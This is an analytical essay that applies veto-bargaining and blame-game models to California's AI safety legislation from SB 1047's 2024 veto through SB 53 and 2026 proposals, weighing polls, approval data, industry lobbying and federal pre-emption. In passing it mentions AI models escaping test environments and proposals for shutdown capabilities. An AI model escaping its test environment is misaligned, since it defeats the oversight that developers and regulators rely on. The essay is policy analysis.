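The governor gives 80 percent of his weight to policy and 20 percent to his standing with voters. On policy alone he would sign anything up to 0.5, but to avoid exposure he will sign anything up to about 0.58. If the legislature gives policy only 30 percent of its weight, a law at 0.58 is worth 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.17 to it and exposing the governor is worth 0.7 × 0.315 = 0.22, so the legislature provokes the veto. If it weighted policy and exposure equally, the law would be worth 0.29 and the exposure 0.16,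 and it would compromise.

Cameron and McCarty derive predictions from the model. Voters must be unsure about the executive, because otherwise they learn nothing from a veto. Provoked vetoes are more likely when voters think the executive agrees with them, since a veto can then do more damage to the executive's reputation. They are also more likely in election years, when both sides care less about policy, and on issues that matter more to the executive than to the legislature. The legislature must still care somewhat about policy. If it didn't, it would try to make a moderate executive look extreme too, and voters would stop learning from vetoes.

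The model also predicts that a veto will lower the executive's approval. Groseclose and McCarty found that presidents' approval fell by about two percentage points after major vetoes, roughly twice the effect of a one-point drop in GDP.

### Did the Legislature expect a veto?

The model doesn't fit California neatly, because one party controls Sacramento. But Cameron and McCarty allow for conflict between factions as well as parties, so legislators who favoured regulation could in theory have wanted to embarrass a governor friendlier to industry.

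Even then, they would have needed to know that Newsom would veto the bill, and press coverage suggests the outcome was open. On the day of the Assembly vote, Lovely (2024) wrote in *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* that Silicon Valley was lobbying Newsom hard to oppose it. Companies would have had less reason to lobby him if his veto had been certain. The Hill described the veto as ending "weeks of skepticism" about what he would do, and KQED called it an "11th hour decision."

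In Gilmour's test of federal vetoes, any sign of doubt about a veto when a bill passed ruled out the blame game. By that rule, SB 1047 was not a blame-game bill. The evidence is a little weaker than the rule requires, because The Hill and KQED were writing after the veto. But Wiener complained that the governor's office had not engaged with his office before the bill passed, which also suggests that he did not know whether it would be vetoed.

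### What voters thought of SB 1047

A legislature can embarrass a governor by provoking a veto only if voters like the bill. Voters may have liked SB 1047, but poll results varied greatly with the wording of the questions.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, found 65 percent support for the bill in its *Poll* in early August 2024. A few days later, Rosenblatt's (2024) *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* reported 28 percent. Rosenblatt's question gave only arguments against the bill, including that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. It did not mention that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

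AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* probably has the fairest wording. AIPI wrote the survey with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, and the main question included arguments from both sides.

| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Arguments in the main question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 4–5 August | Not stated in the summary | 65% | 25% |
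| Rosenblatt | 9–12 August | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, with Ball | 13–14 September | For and against | 62% | 25% |

Support in the joint poll fell to 48 percent, with 33 percent opposed, when the question named prominent people and organisations on each side. Polls conducted for the bill's supporters gave higher figures. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80 percent of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign, but the group was one of the bill's sponsors and had paid for the poll.

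A majority of Californians therefore probably liked the bill when they heard both sides, but few can have held a firm opinion if changing the wording could move support by more than 30 points. AIPI itself said that voters cared less about AI than about other political issues.

The August poll also covered individual provisions, and the results count against the blame-game explanation. Fifty-six percent of voters wanted to keep the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Ten days after the poll, Wiener removed the division from the bill and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat. A legislature hoping to make Newsom look out of step with voters would have kept the popular provisions and let him veto them.

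Public support also does not explain which provisions came back. In the same poll, 82 percent of respondents supported an emergency shutdown capability and 80 percent supported liability for catastrophic harm. Two years later, Newsom's recommendations included the shutdown capability but not the liability.

### Newsom's approval before and after

Newsom's approval fell after the veto, but probably not because of it. The figures below are for likely voters and come from two consecutive editions of the Public Policy Institute of California's survey *Californians and Their Government* (2024). The earlier edition provides the September column and also gives the June results, and the later one provides the October column.

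| Approval among likely voters | June 2024 | September 2024, before the veto | October 2024, after the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom | 47% | 51% | 47% |
| California Legislature | 43% | 48% | 44% |

Each survey has a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the margin for a change between two surveys is about 5 points. The four-point fall could be chance, and surveys of this size could not reliably detect the two-point effect that Groseclose and McCarty found for presidents. September was also an unusually good month for approval ratings. PPIC noted that Newsom, the Legislature, President Biden and Congress had all received their highest ratings of the year.

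Newsom's approval rating and the Legislature's both fell by four points. If voters had blamed Newsom for blocking a bill that legislators supported, his rating should have fallen more than theirs. In October, PPIC also asked likely voters to name the most important issue facing the state. The top answers were the cost of living, housing and homelessness, and AI was not among the categories PPIC reported.

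Newsom's approval among all adults rose from 44 percent in October 2024 to 52 percent in February 2025. PPIC's *Californians’ Changing Views of Their Governor* (2025) attributes the rise to his response to the Los Angeles wildfires, a better state budget and the end of the election campaign, and does not mention AI.

### Bills passed to send a message

Legislators may also pass a doomed bill to make themselves look good rather than to make the governor look bad. The political scientist Frances Lee uses the term "message votes" for votes on attractive-sounding bills that one party supports, the other opposes, and nobody expects to become law. Cameron and Gibson point to House Republicans' votes to repeal all or part of President Obama's health care law. By one count, there were 54 in four years, when Democrats could block every attempt.

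The blame game can't easily explain so many votes, because voters would learn from the first one who was blocking repeal. Cameron and Gibson suggest that the audience was the activists and donors who decide whether a legislator wins the next primary. These supporters don't know whether their representative is a zealot, who shares their policy goals, or a slacker, who only wants to stay in office. A slacker can make the same promises as a zealot but won't put in the effort to pass hopeless bills repeatedly, so passing them can prove that a legislator is a zealot. Supporters want to know this because a zealot will work harder when a real chance to change the law arrives.

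Cameron and Gibson only sketch this model, and they note that it also has an outcome in which neither type makes an effort and supporters re-elect both. Their account still suggests that serious bargaining should produce concessions when a bill returns, while message bills should return almost unchanged. Serious legislators should also avoid override votes they are certain to lose. Between 1975 and 2018, 24 of the 40 failed override votes in the House of Representatives missed the required number by more than 10 percent.

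SB 1047 looks like serious legislation by these standards. Wiener amended it repeatedly to win over its critics, did not force a hopeless override vote, and returned with a much milder bill. The lack of an override vote is weak evidence because California legislators almost never hold one. The concessions are stronger evidence because a legislator who only wanted to show AI safety groups his dedication would have gained more by sending Newsom the same bill again.

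Wiener may still have wanted credit from those groups. A bill can be both a real attempt to change the law and a way to impress supporters, and the 2024 text cannot show how much each motive mattered.

### Industry pressure and national ambition

Unlike veto bargaining, the theory that companies decided the outcome predicts that the bills would follow the companies' positions and that the law would become stricter when companies accepted more regulation.

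The record fits this explanation quite well. Anthropic's letter was a better guide to SB 53 than Newsom's veto message, and OpenAI asked California for stricter rules a month before Newsom's executive order of September 2026. Many supporters of the vetoed bill blamed the industry. In a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action attributed the veto to the "enduring power and influence" of technology companies, and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* made the same accusation.

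But a governor who agreed with the lobbyists from the start would have behaved the same way as one who gave in to them. Companies also lost some of these disputes. Newsom signed SB 53 over the opposition of several trade associations, and later signed SB 813 over TechNet's.

Industry pressure and veto bargaining are compatible explanations. Companies can influence what a governor is willing to sign, and the legislature then has to bargain with that governor. If Wiener made his late concessions on SB 53 to keep the industry from persuading Newsom to veto it, lobbying explains Newsom's position, and bargaining explains why Wiener responded to it.

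Newsom's national ambitions are harder to use as an explanation because they gave him reasons both to sign SB 1047 and to veto it. The YouGov poll suggests that signing it would have pleased voters across the country in 2024, but a veto was the safer choice if he wanted support from technology donors. By November 2026 he was promoting a kill switch in Washington. Ambition can account for both the veto and his later support for a kill switch only if the audience he cared about changed, and there is no direct evidence that it did.

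### Learning what would work

Wiener and the bill's sponsors may have changed their minds about what a good law would contain. If so, we would expect SB 53 to follow the best technical advice, even where it called for stricter rules than Newsom or the industry wanted.

This explanation fits the July text of SB 53, which took its main duties from the expert report, but not the September changes, in which Wiener dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold against the experts' advice.

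Learning may also have come from experience with the law. The Hugging Face hack, for example, exposed a gap in SB 53's incident rules. The bargaining models do not include this kind of learning. In them, the legislature discovers what the governor wants, but both sides already know what each bill would do.

### New dangers

If new capabilities and incidents drove the sequence, the law should have become stricter as evidence of danger grew, regardless of what happened to earlier bills. This fits September 2026 well, when Newsom asked for rules aimed at models that escape from test environments.

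An explanation based only on danger fits 2025 poorly. Newsom's experts reported that evidence of two serious dangers had grown since his veto. That explanation therefore predicts a stronger bill, but the one he signed was far weaker than the one he had rejected. The bargaining models explain the weaker law, but they need a change in Newsom's preferences, or in his beliefs about SB 53, to explain his later proposals.

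Incidents also cannot explain why Illinois passed a bill requiring audits in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face hack. Growing AI capabilities may have contributed, but so may the companies' support for the bill.

### Federal efforts to block state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in which he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposed federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The order could not cancel any state law by itself.

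Pre-emption can change what both sides expect if a state bill fails, but the effect depends on the form of pre-emption. Suppose the status quo is at 0 and the governor's preferred policy is at 0.4, so the governor will sign any bill up to 0.8.

- If there is an even chance that Congress will replace any state policy with a federal standard at 0.2, the governor's limit is still 0.8. The federal standard would apply equally after a signature or a veto, so it does not affect the choice.
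- If the governor also gains 0.05 from being seen to sign a bill, the limit would be 0.85 without the federal threat and 0.9 with it. The credit for signing is certain, while the policy may never take effect.
- If a federal standard at 0.2 will apply only where a state has no law, the governor's limit falls to 0.6, because a veto now leads to a better result.

The legislature may also soften a bill to avoid provoking Congress. If no regulation is at 0 and the legislature's ideal point is at 1, a bill at 0.8 with an even chance of being replaced by no regulation leaves the outcome an average of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 from that ideal. A bill at 0.6 that Congress would leave alone is 0.4 away. The legislature would therefore choose the milder bill even if the governor were willing to sign the stricter one. Ordinary veto bargaining does not predict this concession, because it is meant to satisfy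 Congress rather than the governor.

Some of the record fits the explanation that California legislators and Newsom were responding to possible federal action. Much of Newsom's signing message for SB 53 was about future federal standards, and New York then adopted nearly the same text, which weakened the complaint that companies faced a patchwork of state rules. Trump's order also said the proposed federal law should not override state protections for children. That made child-safety rules a safer subject for state legislators and may have helped SB 1119, which allows lawsuits over harm to children.

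The timing is harder to interpret. Wiener expanded SB 53 on 8 July 2025, a week after the Senate vote and three weeks after the expert report. He may have waited for the report, for the federal ban to fail, or for both. The threat of pre-emption did not stop the states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois and California passed further laws in 2026.

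Federal action could matter more if it gives governors an acceptable alternative to a state law. One possible example is the White House's December 2026 announcement that AI companies would hire outside safety auditors. A governor who thinks those audits will work will see less need for a state audit law, though the case for one becomes stronger if the companies do not keep to the agreement.

### What the bargaining models explain, and what nobody can check

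The explanations do best on different parts of the sequence.

| Explanation | Veto in 2024 | Milder law in 2025 | Stricter proposals in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto bargaining | Yes, if the Legislature misjudged Newsom | Yes | Only if his preferences or beliefs changed |
| Blame game | Unlikely | Allows it but does not require it | No |
| Industry pressure | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Technical learning | No | Explains July, not September | Partly |
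| New dangers | No | No | Yes |
| Federal efforts | No | Possibly | Possibly |

Veto bargaining explains the events of 2024 and 2025 better than the blame game does. Legislators were unsure what Newsom would do, passed a bill he vetoed, and then made concessions. But industry pressure explains those two years about as well, and it better explains which provisions changed. The most convincing account combines the two: companies influenced what Newsom would accept, and the Legislature adjusted to it. For 2026, the incidents matter more than either veto bargaining or industry pressure.

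The answer depends on preferences that nobody can observe. If SB 1047 sits at 1 on a scale of strictness, SB 53 at 0.5 and the original status quo at 0, a governor whose ideal point was anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 could have vetoed the first bill and signed the second. He would have made the same two decisions whether he was below 0.5 and preferred no law to SB 1047, or above 0.5 and preferred SB 1047 to no law but vetoed it strategically, hoping for a milder bill. Newsom's public statements cannot settle which was true of him, but records of what his staff thought he would sign in September 2024 could help.

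Placing the bills on a single line is also a problem because SB 53 is milder than SB 1047 on liability but slightly broader in the training runs it covers, so its position depends on how much weight each provision gets. An analyst who chooses the weights after seeing the result can make almost any sequence look like a concession. A fair test would take the weights from evidence that predates the veto, such as the companies' letters, and use them to predict the next bill.

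The prediction about deadlines fits worst. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of a two-year session, when Cameron and McCarty expect fewer vetoes of important bills. His overall veto rate was also higher that year than in 2025, when vetoed bills could still return within the same session. But those rates include many minor bills that the prediction does not cover, and two years are too few to show a pattern.

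The veto fits the model if the real deadline was the end of Newsom's term. In that case, the model also predicts that he would veto fewer important bills in 2026, his last full year. He did sign the audit, workplace and chatbot bills that September, but the incidents and the companies' change of position also made those signatures more likely, so they are weak evidence for the model. Choosing the deadline after the veto also makes the prediction much harder to disprove.
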